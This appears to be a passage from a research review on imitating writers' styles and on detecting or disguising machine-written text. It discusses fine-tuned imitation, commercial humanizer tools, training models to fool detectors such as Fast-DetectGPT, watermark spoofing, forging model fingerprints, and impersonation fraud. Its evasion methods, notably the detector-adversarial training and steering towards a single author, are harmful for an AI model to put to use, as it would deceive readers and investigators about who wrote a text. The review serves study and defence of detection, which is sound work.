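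The random forest scored 0.76 on the bloggers' own unseen posts, so it linked the imitations to the bloggers more reliably than it linked their real writing. This is probably because its training posts included those that GPT-2 had trained on, so it could recognise the phrases and subjects that GPT-2 reused. Jones and colleagues therefore retrained the programs on posts that GPT-2 had never seen.

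| Texts and program | Genuine posts | Imitations, program trained on other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs, BERT | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Blogs, random forest | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Tweets, BERTweet (a version of BERT for tweets) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Tweets, BERT | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Tweets, random forest | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The imitations now scored below genuine posts, but still far above chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers of attribution software could defend against imitation by keeping a private set of each person's writing, though they note that this is difficult on a public platform such as Twitter.

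They also removed imitations that were only a few character edits away from a training post. This made little difference on the blogs, but on the tweets BERTweet's score fell slightly and the random forest's fell substantially. The check compares whole posts, so it would miss a new post assembled from phrases in several old ones. But the results barely changed when the simpler programs used only measurements of style, which suggests GPT-2 had learned more than each person's favourite subjects.

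Choosing among five candidates, as in the McCarthy experiment, may inflate these scores more than copying does, because random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Suppose a set of imitations has an average distance of 0.45 from the target, about the same as GPT 5.2's reviews in Gupta and Ishihara's test, and 0.52 from each of the other four candidates. If the distances vary independently, with the same spread as the earlier bell curves, fewer than 1% of the imitations would pass a verifier with a threshold of 0.265. About half would still be closer to the target than to any other candidate, and so would be attributed to the target in a choice among the five. A forger could therefore do well in an experiment like this one with texts that a verifier would almost always reject.

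### Five fan-fiction authors

Alperin and colleagues tested imitation against the same BigBird verifier they had used for obfuscation. As targets, they chose the five most prolific authors in their fan-fiction collection, with four to eight stories by each to learn from. They then rewrote stories by hundreds of other people, trying to make the verifier match them to a target. They left out the celebrity tweets because the language models might already have learned the celebrities' styles.

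One method, STRAP, trained GPT-2 to turn plain paraphrases of the target's sentences back into the originals, then applied the model to paraphrases of other people's stories. The other method, a pipeline with no training on the target, retrieved passages from the target's stories and had Mistral describe their style and apply it. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed from "different authors" to "same author".

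| Target | Trained GPT-2 | Mistral, one story | Mistral, three stories | Mistral, all stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| B | 30% | 37% | 65% | 35% |
| C | 52% | 52% | 79% | 75% |
| D | 11% | 11% | 46% | 48% |
| E | 77% | 78% | 59% | 42% |

Alperin and colleagues report an average of 50% for Mistral with all the stories and 55% for Mixtral, a larger model in the same family. The trained GPT-2 averaged 44%. The maximum success rate of 78% in their summary is for author E with one story. With all of E's stories, the rate was 42%.

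Alperin and colleagues conclude that three stories work better than more. The figures fit this conclusion for four of the five authors, but the one-story column is almost identical to the column for the trained GPT-2. Two such different methods would be very unlikely to agree so closely by coincidence on authors as different as D and E. They don't explain the resemblance, and one of the columns may contain an error.

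The experiment also lacks a control. The researchers used only pairs that the verifier had correctly judged to be by different authors, so none of the original stories passed as the target author's. Any rewriting changes a text's score, so some scores near the threshold would cross it by chance. Paraphrasing the stories without imitating anyone would have shown how many did.

The rewrites also did not reliably keep the original meaning. In one example, a forger who needed a particular message could not have used either model's version. In the original, a man sighs with relief because some papers weren't important, and a character's wings then knock him down. GPT-2's version omits the relief and has a woman who has "been expecting a little more", a phrase that occurs twice in the same sentence. Mistral's version has a first-person narrator who exclaims "Holy crap".

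### Imitations judged by readers

The strongest evidence that training improves imitation comes from human readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Salman Rushdie and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task. Both the writers and the models received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage to write. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passages to be recreated.

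Readers then saw a human and a machine imitation side by side, without knowing which was which. They judged which was closer in style to the author's original passage and, separately, which was better written. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own excerpts. The general readers were 516 college-educated people.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. For style, the experts' ratio was 0.16 with prompting and 8.16 with fine-tuning. The second figure doesn't mean that experts chose the machine eight times as often. It divides the odds of choosing a machine excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one, and in a choice between two those odds are each other's inverse. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the machine, then

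$$\mathrm{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 8.16 therefore corresponds to 74%. The table converts all the ratios in this way.

| Share choosing the machine excerpt | Style, prompted | Style, fine-tuned | Quality, prompted | Quality, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert readers | 29% | 74% | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 80% | 57% | 70% |

After fine-tuning, the model won most of the experts' comparisons on style, whereas it had lost most of them with prompting alone. With both groups of readers pooled, the fine-tuned model won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors. The amount of text by each author made no visible difference to the results. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which suggests that fine-tuning also removed much of the model's own style.

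However, judges compared the machine excerpts with human imitations, not with the authors' own writing. A fine-tuned model's excerpt could win by being closer to Rushdie's style than a talented student's attempt, yet still be easy to tell from the real Rushdie. The fine-tuned models also had each author's complete works, while the writers received only 20 excerpts. Each fine-tuned model contributed a single excerpt, so thousands of judgments rest on just 30 machine texts.

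Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for copying with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The scores of 0.16 to 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1, indicate little overlap with the authors' own passages. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the model was prompted, and the machine's excerpt in 62% after fine-tuning. It used the same 28 writers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

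Two other studies asked people to judge imitations of somebody they knew. In *IMPersona* (2025), models used private individuals' text messages to imitate them in chats with their acquaintances. The best fine-tuned model passed as the person 44% of the time, and the best prompted one 25%. Training on 500 examples was enough to beat the prompted models. But the best fine-tuned model could also look up information about the person's life, so its advantage doesn't come from style alone. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the best predictors of whether an acquaintance would notice the imitation were how often the two people texted each other and previous experience with AI.

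In *Panza* (2024), a locally run assistant trained on its user's mail wrote emails for acquaintances to judge. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports that more than half of the emails from models trained on just 75 messages passed as genuine, even though the readers had been primed to be suspicious. The same readers doubted 24% of the genuine emails and 64% of those from the untrained model. The test used only five emails per writer in each condition, so the percentages are rough.

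Training doesn't always recover a person's style. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 414 paragraphs from one researcher's papers to turn machine-edited paragraphs back into that researcher's prose. Language models judging the results rated them 22% less machine-like on average than the edited versions. But a classifier gave them a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 of being the researcher's writing, where 0.5 is the dividing line, and measurements such as sentence length barely moved towards the researcher's average. Text can therefore become less machine-like without becoming recognisable as a particular person's. This is a single case, though, and the target style may have been unusually indistinct because some of the papers had co-authors.

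### Separating style from copied content

In a more recent experiment, Wang, Lau and colleagues measured both copying and imitation (*EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, 2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on books by 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. Their method, EDITORS, first trains the model on plain restatements of each passage, which keep the events and names but lose the style. This training identifies directions in the model's internal activations that mainly carry content. EDITORS then suppresses those directions while training the model on the original passages.

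Six attribution classifiers assigned each generated passage to one of the 30 authors, so chance was about 3%. In a second test, the model also received a short description of what to write about. The table gives the share of passages attributed to the target author, the score for following the description, and BLEU, which here measures overlap with the author's training texts.

| Method | Attributed, free subject | BLEU, free subject | Attributed, set subject | Followed the description | BLEU, set subject |
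|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 24% | 4 | 11% | 99.9 | 17 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53% | 40 | 44% | 60 | 47 |
| EDITORS | 57% | 27 | 55% | 68 | 27 |

Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled the attribution rate, but the output also overlapped heavily with the training texts. EDITORS reduced the overlap without lowering the rate. In another comparison, the researchers trained the model on the original passages for a while before suppressing the content. BLEU rose from 27 to 46, but the attribution rate stayed at about 54%. More copying therefore doesn't always raise an imitation's measured success, which is some evidence that the fine-tuned models had also learned style.

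Wang, Lau and colleagues warn that part of the apparent match may still come from overlap. A BLEU score of 27 is also hard to interpret without knowing what an author's own unseen passages would score.

In a separate test, the same classifiers averaged 62% accuracy on the authors' genuine passages, so by that measure the imitations were almost as recognisable as real writing. But four of the six classifiers also used the EDITORS method and had learned to ignore content in a similar way to the generator. This overlap is less worrying because the other two ranked the methods in the same order. The Gutenberg authors' work is also likely to be in the original training data of both GPT-4 and Llama, so the results may not apply to private individuals.

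Controlling the subject involved a trade-off. GPT-4 almost always wrote what the description asked for, while the fine-tuned models often didn't. This matters more to a forger than to a novelist, because a forged payment request has to include the right amount.

### Why the results disagree

The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Generator | Text by the target | Questioned text | Verifier and threshold | Control for topic | Check for copying | Result |
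|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 50–250 posts | About 100 words (blogs) or 14 (tweets) | Attribution among five, no threshold | One test with style measurements only | Exact copies removed, near-copies in one test | F1 from about 0.4 to above 0.8 on blogs |
| Alperin and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned; Mistral and Mixtral, pipeline | 4–8 stories | About 250 tokens | BigBird, score of 0.29 (equal error rate) | None reported | None reported | 11–79% |
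| Zeng and Nini | GPT-4o, prompted | 2,000 tokens (tweets) | About 500 tokens (tweets) | Six verifiers, calibrated ratio above 1 | One source text per genre, content masked for three verifiers | None reported | Mostly rejected |
| Gupta and Ishihara | Six commercial models, prompted | Three reviews of about 700 words | About 700 words | LUAR, distance of 0.2648 | New product category | Shared sentences and three-word sequences | 0–2.5%, and 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro |
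| Chakrabarty and colleagues | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Complete works | Up to 450 words | Expert readers, choice between two imitations | Same content for both imitations | ROUGE-L | Machine chosen 74% of the time |
| Wang, Lau and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Passages from published books | Literary passages | Six classifiers, choice among 30 authors | Content suppressed, subject set in one test | BLEU | 55–57% |

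Training explains part of the gap. Three experiments compared prompting with fine-tuning under the same judges, and fine-tuning scored higher in all three: 53% against 24% for prompting on the Gutenberg authors, 74% against 29% with expert readers, and 44% against 25% with acquaintances. In the Gutenberg test, the fine-tuned model was much smaller than the prompted model, GPT-4.

But training cannot explain why Alperin and colleagues' results differ so much from those of Zeng and Nini. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters and no training on the target, passed half the time in Alperin and colleagues' study, while GPT-4o usually failed in Zeng and Nini's. The pipeline is one possible reason, though Zeng and Nini's most elaborate prompting method also produced drafts in several stages and brought no consistent gain. The verifier seems a more likely reason. Alperin and colleagues tested a single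 neural network that processed the full text, and shorter excerpts gave it less evidence. Zeng and Nini used several kinds of verifier and calibrated each one.

The studies also define success differently. The two studies with a choice among authors would count an imitation as successful if it was closer to its target than to the other authors, and the readers chose between two imitations. Only the other three required an imitation to pass a fixed threshold. All of the low success rates come from those three, but they tested only one fine-tuned model, the GPT-2 that Alperin and colleagues trained. None of the studies tested a recent fine-tuned model against LambdaG or another calibrated forensic verifier, and Zeng and Nini explicitly excluded fine-tuning. The low success rates for prompting are therefore weak evidence of how well these verifiers would reject imitations by a fine-tuned model.

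One experiment could separate these explanations. It would use consenting private individuals whose writing is not on the web, and divide each person's texts into three sets: one for the generator, one for the verifier, and one for testing the verifier on genuine texts. The same model would write about the same new topics in three conditions: without information about the target, with samples in a prompt, and after fine-tuning. Every verifier would be tested on every text at two or more lengths, with thresholds set to give the same rate of false matches on ordinary human writing. Rivera Soto and colleagues' style-aware paraphraser could be a fourth condition.

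The most useful control would be a model trained on the wrong person. If $S(i \to j)$ is the share of texts from a model trained on person $i$ that a verifier attributes to person $j$, then the effect of learning $A$'s style in particular is

$$S(A \to A) - S(B \to A)$$

where $B$ is someone who writes in the same genre. Suppose the model trained on $A$ passes as $A$ 50% of the time, and the one trained on $B$ also passes as $A$ 40% of the time. Then most of the success comes from sounding like an ordinary human writer in that genre, and only 10 percentage points come from imitating $A$. Repeating the calculation after removing every text that shares long phrases with $A$'s training set would show how much of that difference depends on copying.

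## Disguising machine-written text

Someone who only wants to hide that a language model wrote a text has more options than someone imitating a particular writer, because the result can resemble any human's writing. An ordinary paraphrase can still fail, because it tends to add the paraphrasing model's own style, which a machine-text detector may recognize.

### What detectors measure

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model of their own and calculate how probable each word was, because models tend to write more probable words than people do. Raw probability isn't enough, since some passages leave a writer little choice of words and others leave a great deal. Fast-DetectGPT corrects for this with the score

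$$d = \frac{\sum_t \log p(w_t) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $p(w_t)$ is the probability of the $t$-th word given the words before it. The average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are the values the sum would have if the model had drawn every word itself. A high score points to a machine.

Suppose that after "The food was", the model gives "good" a probability of 0.5, "fine" 0.3 and "odd" 0.2. If the model picked the next word using these probabilities, the logarithm of the chosen word's probability would average −1.03. "Good" raises the score because its logarithm, −0.69, is above that average, and "odd" lowers it because its logarithm, −1.61, is below. Binoculars, another common detector, makes a similar correction by comparing the predictions of two models. Neither detector needs examples of machine-written text.

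Developers build trained classifiers by collecting human and machine texts, labeling them, and training a neural network to tell them apart. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram work this way. A classifier can learn any difference between the two collections, including accidental ones. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examined ten collections of scientific texts. In several of them, the human texts kept the line breaks of the PDF files they came from, while each machine text was a single block. Changing only the line breaks in machine-written abstracts reversed 20% to 27% of one public detector's correct decisions. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, also found that changing the formatting could reverse a verdict. It concludes that a "machine text" verdict is not a claim about authorship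 and can't justify an accusation.

Classifiers may also learn to recognize chatbot style rather than machine-written text in general. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions, which gives chatbots much of their recognizable manner. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model continue sentences by human writers. GPTZero put the average probability of human authorship at 96.7% for the base model's continuations and 30.3% for the instruction-tuned model's. Pangram's averages were 98.8% and 17.1%. The detectors therefore seem to have responded largely to traces of the later training.

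The third signal is style. Instruction-tuned models write more alike than people do, so their texts lie close together in a style embedding, while human texts are scattered. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector based on this difference. The analyst averages the embeddings of a few texts known to be machine-written, and the detector scores a questioned text by its cosine similarity to that average.

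### Paraphrase and commercial tools

In 2023, two groups showed that paraphrasing could defeat many of the detectors then in use. Krishna and colleagues trained a paraphrasing model called DIPPER. According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), its paraphrases evaded GPTZero, OpenAI's classifier, DetectGPT and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output). *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results with a lighter paraphraser.

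Companies now sell such rewriting to the public. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of machine-edited academic abstracts after one commercial tool had rewritten them. Yet when a model had only lightly edited human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. An author who openly has a model polish an abstract may therefore be more likely to face an accusation than someone who disguises the model's work. Pangram also flagged 14.9% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of these may not be false alarms, because their authors may have used a model.

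The tools often damage the text. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, compared the output of 11 commercial tools with the originals and checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases had survived. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changes were to phrases in quotation marks that nobody had said, so rewording them did not always make the text false. But 10 of the 11 tools altered a number or a name in at least a fifth of the documents. Tools that evaded detectors better were not reliably worse at keeping details, so the damage doesn't appear to be simply a consequence of evading them. Each tool's rate is based on only 20 documents.

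Probability-based detectors can fail even on text that nobody has tried to disguise. Wang, Zhu and Chen had models rewrite passages by US federal agencies in stereotypically machine-like prose. On rewrites by two 2026 models, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so more often than not they rated a human original as more machine-like than a rewrite. The instructions called for abstract wording and long sentences, which may have made the rewrites less predictable than a model's ordinary prose.

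A general-purpose model did much better in the same study. Jev, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, had an AUROC of 0.94 on all the machine rewrites and 0.86 after another program had disguised them. But at a threshold of 0.5, it misclassified 24% of the human originals as machine-written.

### The style that evasion leaves behind

Someone who controls the model can go further than paraphrase and train it to produce text that a detector rates as human. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style*, tested whether this training also removes the model's style. They had Mistral 7B write replies to Reddit comments, then trained one copy of the model to fool Fast-DetectGPT and another to fool StyleDetect, the style detector that members of the same group had developed. In this experiment, StyleDetect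 had one reference text by the original model. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

| Source of the machine text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Trained against StyleDetect | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT also defeated Binoculars, which uses a similar signal. But StyleDetect's average stayed at 0.95, and even training directly against StyleDetect barely affected it.

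The AUROC of 0.18 means that Fast-DetectGPT rated the human text as more machine-like in 82% of pairs, so the altered text could still be distinguished from human writing. If an analyst knew about the training and reversed the scores, the AUROC would be 0.82, which is higher than the detector's AUROC on the original model. The training had made the text less predictable than human writing, but in a style that few people on Reddit use. For example, one altered reply to a comment about a television series began "Wishing for 'Ramsay Snow' mention or Jon's retort, yet appreciating the dogs' presence instead".

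Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute the failure against StyleDetect to the variety of human styles, which means "write like a human" doesn't describe any particular style. One person may write entirely in capitals and another entirely in lower case, and a model can't move towards both at once.

A simplified embedding with two numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose one person's texts lie at (1, 0) and another's at (0, 1), a cosine distance of 1 apart. If a model must resemble both equally, its texts would end up at (0.71, 0.71), only 0.29 from each person's. They would be close to both, but they would all lie at a single point where neither person's texts do. A detector with a sample from that point could easily recognize the rest.

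Another, simpler reason may be that the training compared pairs of Mistral's own replies and rewarded the more human-looking one. If both replies had similar styles, choosing between them would teach the model little about writing in a different style.

In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) used preference training to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards human-written BBC news articles and away from its own. The F1 score of the detector Binoculars fell from 0.99 to 0.33, roughly what a detector would score by giving every article the same label. They also compared grammatical features of the human and machine articles using Pillai's trace, a statistic that rises from 0 towards 1 as two groups become easier to separate. It barely changed, from 0.763 before the training to 0.764 afterwards.

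The training seems to have changed how the machine's writing differed from human writing without reducing the overall difference. The F1 of a classifier that Pedrotti and colleagues had trained on such features in the original articles also fell, from 0.94 to 0.69. Since the human and machine-written articles remained just as separable, retraining the classifier on the new articles would probably recover much of the loss. When the researchers chose training examples that differed most on the ten most informative features, Pillai's trace fell only to 0.714.

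### The reference samples

In their larger experiments, Rivera Soto and colleagues gave StyleDetect 100 machine-written reference texts from the same collection as the test material, none of them altered by an evasion method. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars received no examples, and the trained classifiers used training data from other collections. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the value of style as a signal, because StyleDetect also had information about the kind of machine text in the test.

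Their later paper, *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026), helps to separate the two advantages because it tests several embeddings with the same small sets of reference texts. It scores them with a stricter version of AUROC, which considers only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of human texts. Chance is still 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

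| Detector | No references | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.69 | – | – |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.65 | – | – |
| SBERT, an embedding of meaning | – | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Three versions of LUAR | – | 0.60–0.61 | 0.87–0.89 |
| LUSR, a newer style embedding | – | 0.69 | 0.96 |

References matter a great deal to style detectors: LUAR did worse than Binoculars with one reference but far better with five. One reference was enough for an AUROC of 0.96 in the Mistral experiment, but that result used the ordinary score, which is less strict. References alone don't explain the detectors' success, because SBERT had the same references and remained weak.

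The references don't have to come from the model that wrote the questioned text. In a test on Reddit comments with three newer models, StyleDetect's strict AUROC was 0.81 to 0.92 when the 100 references came from the model being detected, and 0.75 to 0.91 when they came from one of the others. This suggests the models share much of their style. A teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student might have used could therefore build a useful reference set by giving the assignment to several chatbots. However, all three models tested were fairly small open models, so the test doesn't show how well references from them would help detect text by a leading commercial model.

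LUSR can also work without references at test time. Its developers train this version to place machine texts close to a fixed point, and it treats anything far from that point as human. On a benchmark of texts by 27 models, its strict AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.54 for Binoculars. It still relied on examples, however, because it had trained on about 319,000 labelled texts from the same benchmark.

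References can also help against known disguises. When the reference set included both unaltered machine text and paraphrases by DIPPER, LUSR's strict AUROC stayed above 0.90 even after DIPPER had rewritten most of the questioned texts. Analysts can prepare this way only for disguises they have already seen.

### Aiming at one person

Rivera Soto and colleagues then produced a counterexample to their own finding by steering each machine text towards the style of one randomly chosen human author, while also training the system to avoid detection. Each text had only one style to match, which removed the conflict between human styles. The resulting text evaded every detector they tested, including StyleDetect, when the detector was given only one document.

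The steered text was less faithful to the original than a plain paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.86 compared with 0.93. It could also contain mistakes that a language model rarely makes by default. In one product review, a machine that "brews delicious coffee quickly" became one whose "coffee taste so good and in a minute". The system reproduced such habits from people's informal writing, which probably helped it evade detection.

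This is weaker than the imitation in the previous section. The text only had to look as though some person had written it, and the chosen author served as a consistent model to follow. Rivera Soto and colleagues measured how similar the text was to the author's style, but not whether a verifier would attribute it to that author.

In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) report that rewriting 991 machine-written answers using samples of named authors' prose lowered one detector's median score from 100% to 0%. They tested no other detector, did not compare these rewrites with generic ones, and did not measure whether the answers kept their meaning.

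### Why several documents help

The steered texts became detectable again when Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over a group of documents and judged the group as a whole. The table gives the strict AUROC of the best detector for each group size, on blog posts generated by three newer open models.

| Posts in the group | Unaltered machine text | Text steered towards human authors |
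|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the usual scaling of this score, 0.59 means the detector caught about 18% of the steered posts on average while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of human posts. Random guessing would catch about half of one percent. The disguise therefore made a verdict on any single post unreliable. Each post still contained some evidence, so the detector caught about 74% with five posts and about 95% with ten.

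The posts averaged about 100 tokens, so ten of them fill roughly two pages. Detection recovered more slowly in other genres. With ten documents, the best detector scored 0.68 on Reddit comments and 0.62 on Amazon reviews. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that blogs were easier to detect because they had trained their system on Reddit, where people write less formally.

A detector can also treat each paragraph of a text as a separate sample. In a test on 250 essays, the best detector scored 0.53 against the most effective version of the disguise when given one paragraph, and 0.74 when given five. A long essay therefore provides more evidence than a comment, though five paragraphs still weren't enough for a reliable verdict in this test.

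The theory behind this starts with the most that any detector could achieve with one text. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between human and machine writing, which is the largest possible difference between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that any rule could flag. Sadasivan and colleagues derived the limit

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \delta - \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

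If $\delta$ is 0.1, even a perfect detector can't exceed an AUROC of about 0.60. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would become unreliable as models improved and $\delta$ shrank. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the limit applies to a single sample. They showed that detection becomes possible with enough independent samples, as long as human and machine text are not identical, and that the number needed grows in proportion to $1/\delta^2$. Halving the difference between human and machine text therefore quadruples the number of documents an analyst needs.

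A small calculation shows how weak evidence adds up. Suppose that a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for human and machine documents, and that its ordinary AUROC on one document is 0.60. If an analyst averages the scores of $n$ independent documents, the gap between the two groups stays the same, but the random variation shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The AUROC becomes

$$\Phi\left(0.253\sqrt{n}\right)$$

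where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

This assumes that documents by one person are independent tests, but they aren't. Some people always write in a way that detectors score as machine-like, and averaging more of their documents only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of the variation in scores comes from such lasting differences between writers.

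| Documents | AUROC, all variation independent | AUROC, one-fifth from the writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

As the analyst collects more independent documents, the detector goes from little better than chance to almost perfect. In the last column, it never exceeds 0.71, however many documents there are. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes an extension of Chakraborty and colleagues' result to dependent samples, where the gain depends on the number of independent groups and the number of samples in each.

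Detection might improve more slowly than the experiment suggests when an investigator wants to know whether a machine runs a particular account. The test collections contained one text by each human author, so the human groups apparently combined writing by different people, and lasting differences between writers would largely cancel out. The machine groups also mixed styles, because the researchers chose a new author to follow for each text. The investigator has many posts from one source and must compare them with accounts that each belong to one person. The reported results also come from whichever detector did best at each group size, which an investigator wouldn't know in advance.

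Accounts that mix human and machine-written posts are also harder to detect. If a machine wrote only half of an account's posts, the average score is half as far from the human average as it would be if a machine had written them all. By the calculation above, an analyst would then need about four times as many posts for the same accuracy.

Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging a source, such as an author or an account, from several writing samples instead of each document separately. That suits a platform looking for automated accounts better than a teacher with one essay from each student. Pooling essays from the whole class might show that some students had used a model, but not which ones.

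### Forging a model's fingerprint

Each model's writing habits can also identify it. A customer might use them to check whether a company that charges for an expensive model is secretly supplying a cheaper one. Most of the evidence that models can be identified this way comes from unaltered text, as in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

*Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewriting a text could redirect its attribution from one model to another. Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT models summarized the same documents, so that differences in subject couldn't reveal the source. Classifiers correctly identified which of the four had written a summary 85.9% of the time. The researchers then rewrote each summary so that the classifiers would attribute it to a chosen one of the other three models. They succeeded in 60.8% of cases,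 although the rewriting system had no access to the classifiers.

Moving a text away from its source was easier, and the classifiers stopped naming the true source in 85.7% of cases. They attributed about 71% of those texts to the chosen model, compared with the 33% expected if the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other three models. Two existing rewriting programs made the classifiers miss the source in 61% and 66% of cases, but made them name the chosen model in only 20% and 23% of all cases, about what an even spread would produce.

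The success rate varied with the material, from 47% on summaries of scientific papers to 70% on news. Claude was the hardest model to imitate, with an average success rate of 40%, compared with 64% to 70% for the others. The rewrites passed as Claude's only 5% of the time on summaries of scientific papers.

The forger also had an easier task because the classifiers could choose from only a few answers, as in the attribution experiments with human authors. When Yuan and colleagues added the open model Gemma as a possible answer, the same news rewrites succeeded only 41% of the time. But after further training, the system made Gemma's own summaries pass as a chosen commercial model's 68% of the time, even with Gemma on the list. This case matters most to the customer, since a dishonest supplier would want to pass off a cheap model's output as an expensive model's.

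A classifier's accuracy on unaltered text therefore doesn't measure how strongly its verdict supports a claim about a text's origin. Suppose the classifier attributes a summary to Claude. It would do so for about 86% of Claude's real summaries and, if its errors are spread evenly, about 5% of another model's, so the likelihood ratio in favour of Claude is about 18. If the alternative is that somebody rewrote another model's summary to look like Claude's, the classifier would attribute it to Claude about 61% of the time, using the average success rate. The ratio then falls to 1.4, which is almost no evidence.

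How reliable the verdict is depends on whether anyone had the means and a reason to forge the text. If one in ten of the other models' summaries had gone through such a rewrite, the ratio would be about 8. Fingerprints are probably still useful to a researcher estimating how much of the web a particular model wrote, since few people bother to forge them, but a customer who suspects a supplier of fraud can't assume that forgery is rare.

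Style is poor proof of origin because anyone who can collect a model's output can train another system to imitate its style. A watermark depends on a secret key but can still be forged, as Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *RLSpoofer*. Server logs and a cryptographically signed record of which model produced a text are better evidence because they don't depend on how the text reads. But they are only as trustworthy as whoever keeps the logs or holds the signing key, which is a problem if that party is the supplier under suspicion.

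## Impersonation and fraud

A false message may be read first by its recipient and later by a forensic analyst. The recipient sees it once, usually among other messages, and decides within minutes whether to reply or pay. The analyst compares it with the supposed sender's genuine writing, often months later, when somebody has already lost money or disappeared. Most of the imitation tests described so far resemble the analyst's task. An imitation that every verifier rejects can still fool the recipient, and later detection may not matter to a fraudster who already has the money.

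### What readers notice

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, tested readers who knew the supposed authors only from public life. They took questions from 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme, and had ChatGPT answer them as the politicians, journalists and other guests who had appeared. A representative sample of 948 British people rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, by 0.66 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time and by 0.22 when they compared the two side by side.

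These readers had some idea of what each guest might say. When they saw a real answer under the name of a randomly chosen public figure, they rated it 0.46 standard deviations less authentic than under the right name. But they missed large differences in style. ChatGPT rarely used phrases such as "I think", which the guests used often, and it had a more varied vocabulary and repeated more of the question's words. In a preliminary test, a language model distinguished imitated answers from real ones with 89% accuracy, so the text contained evidence that the readers didn't use.

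The comparison favoured ChatGPT because the real answers were transcripts of people speaking live on television. Several participants pointed out that the guests had no time to prepare. Carefully written statements by the same people might have been harder to beat.

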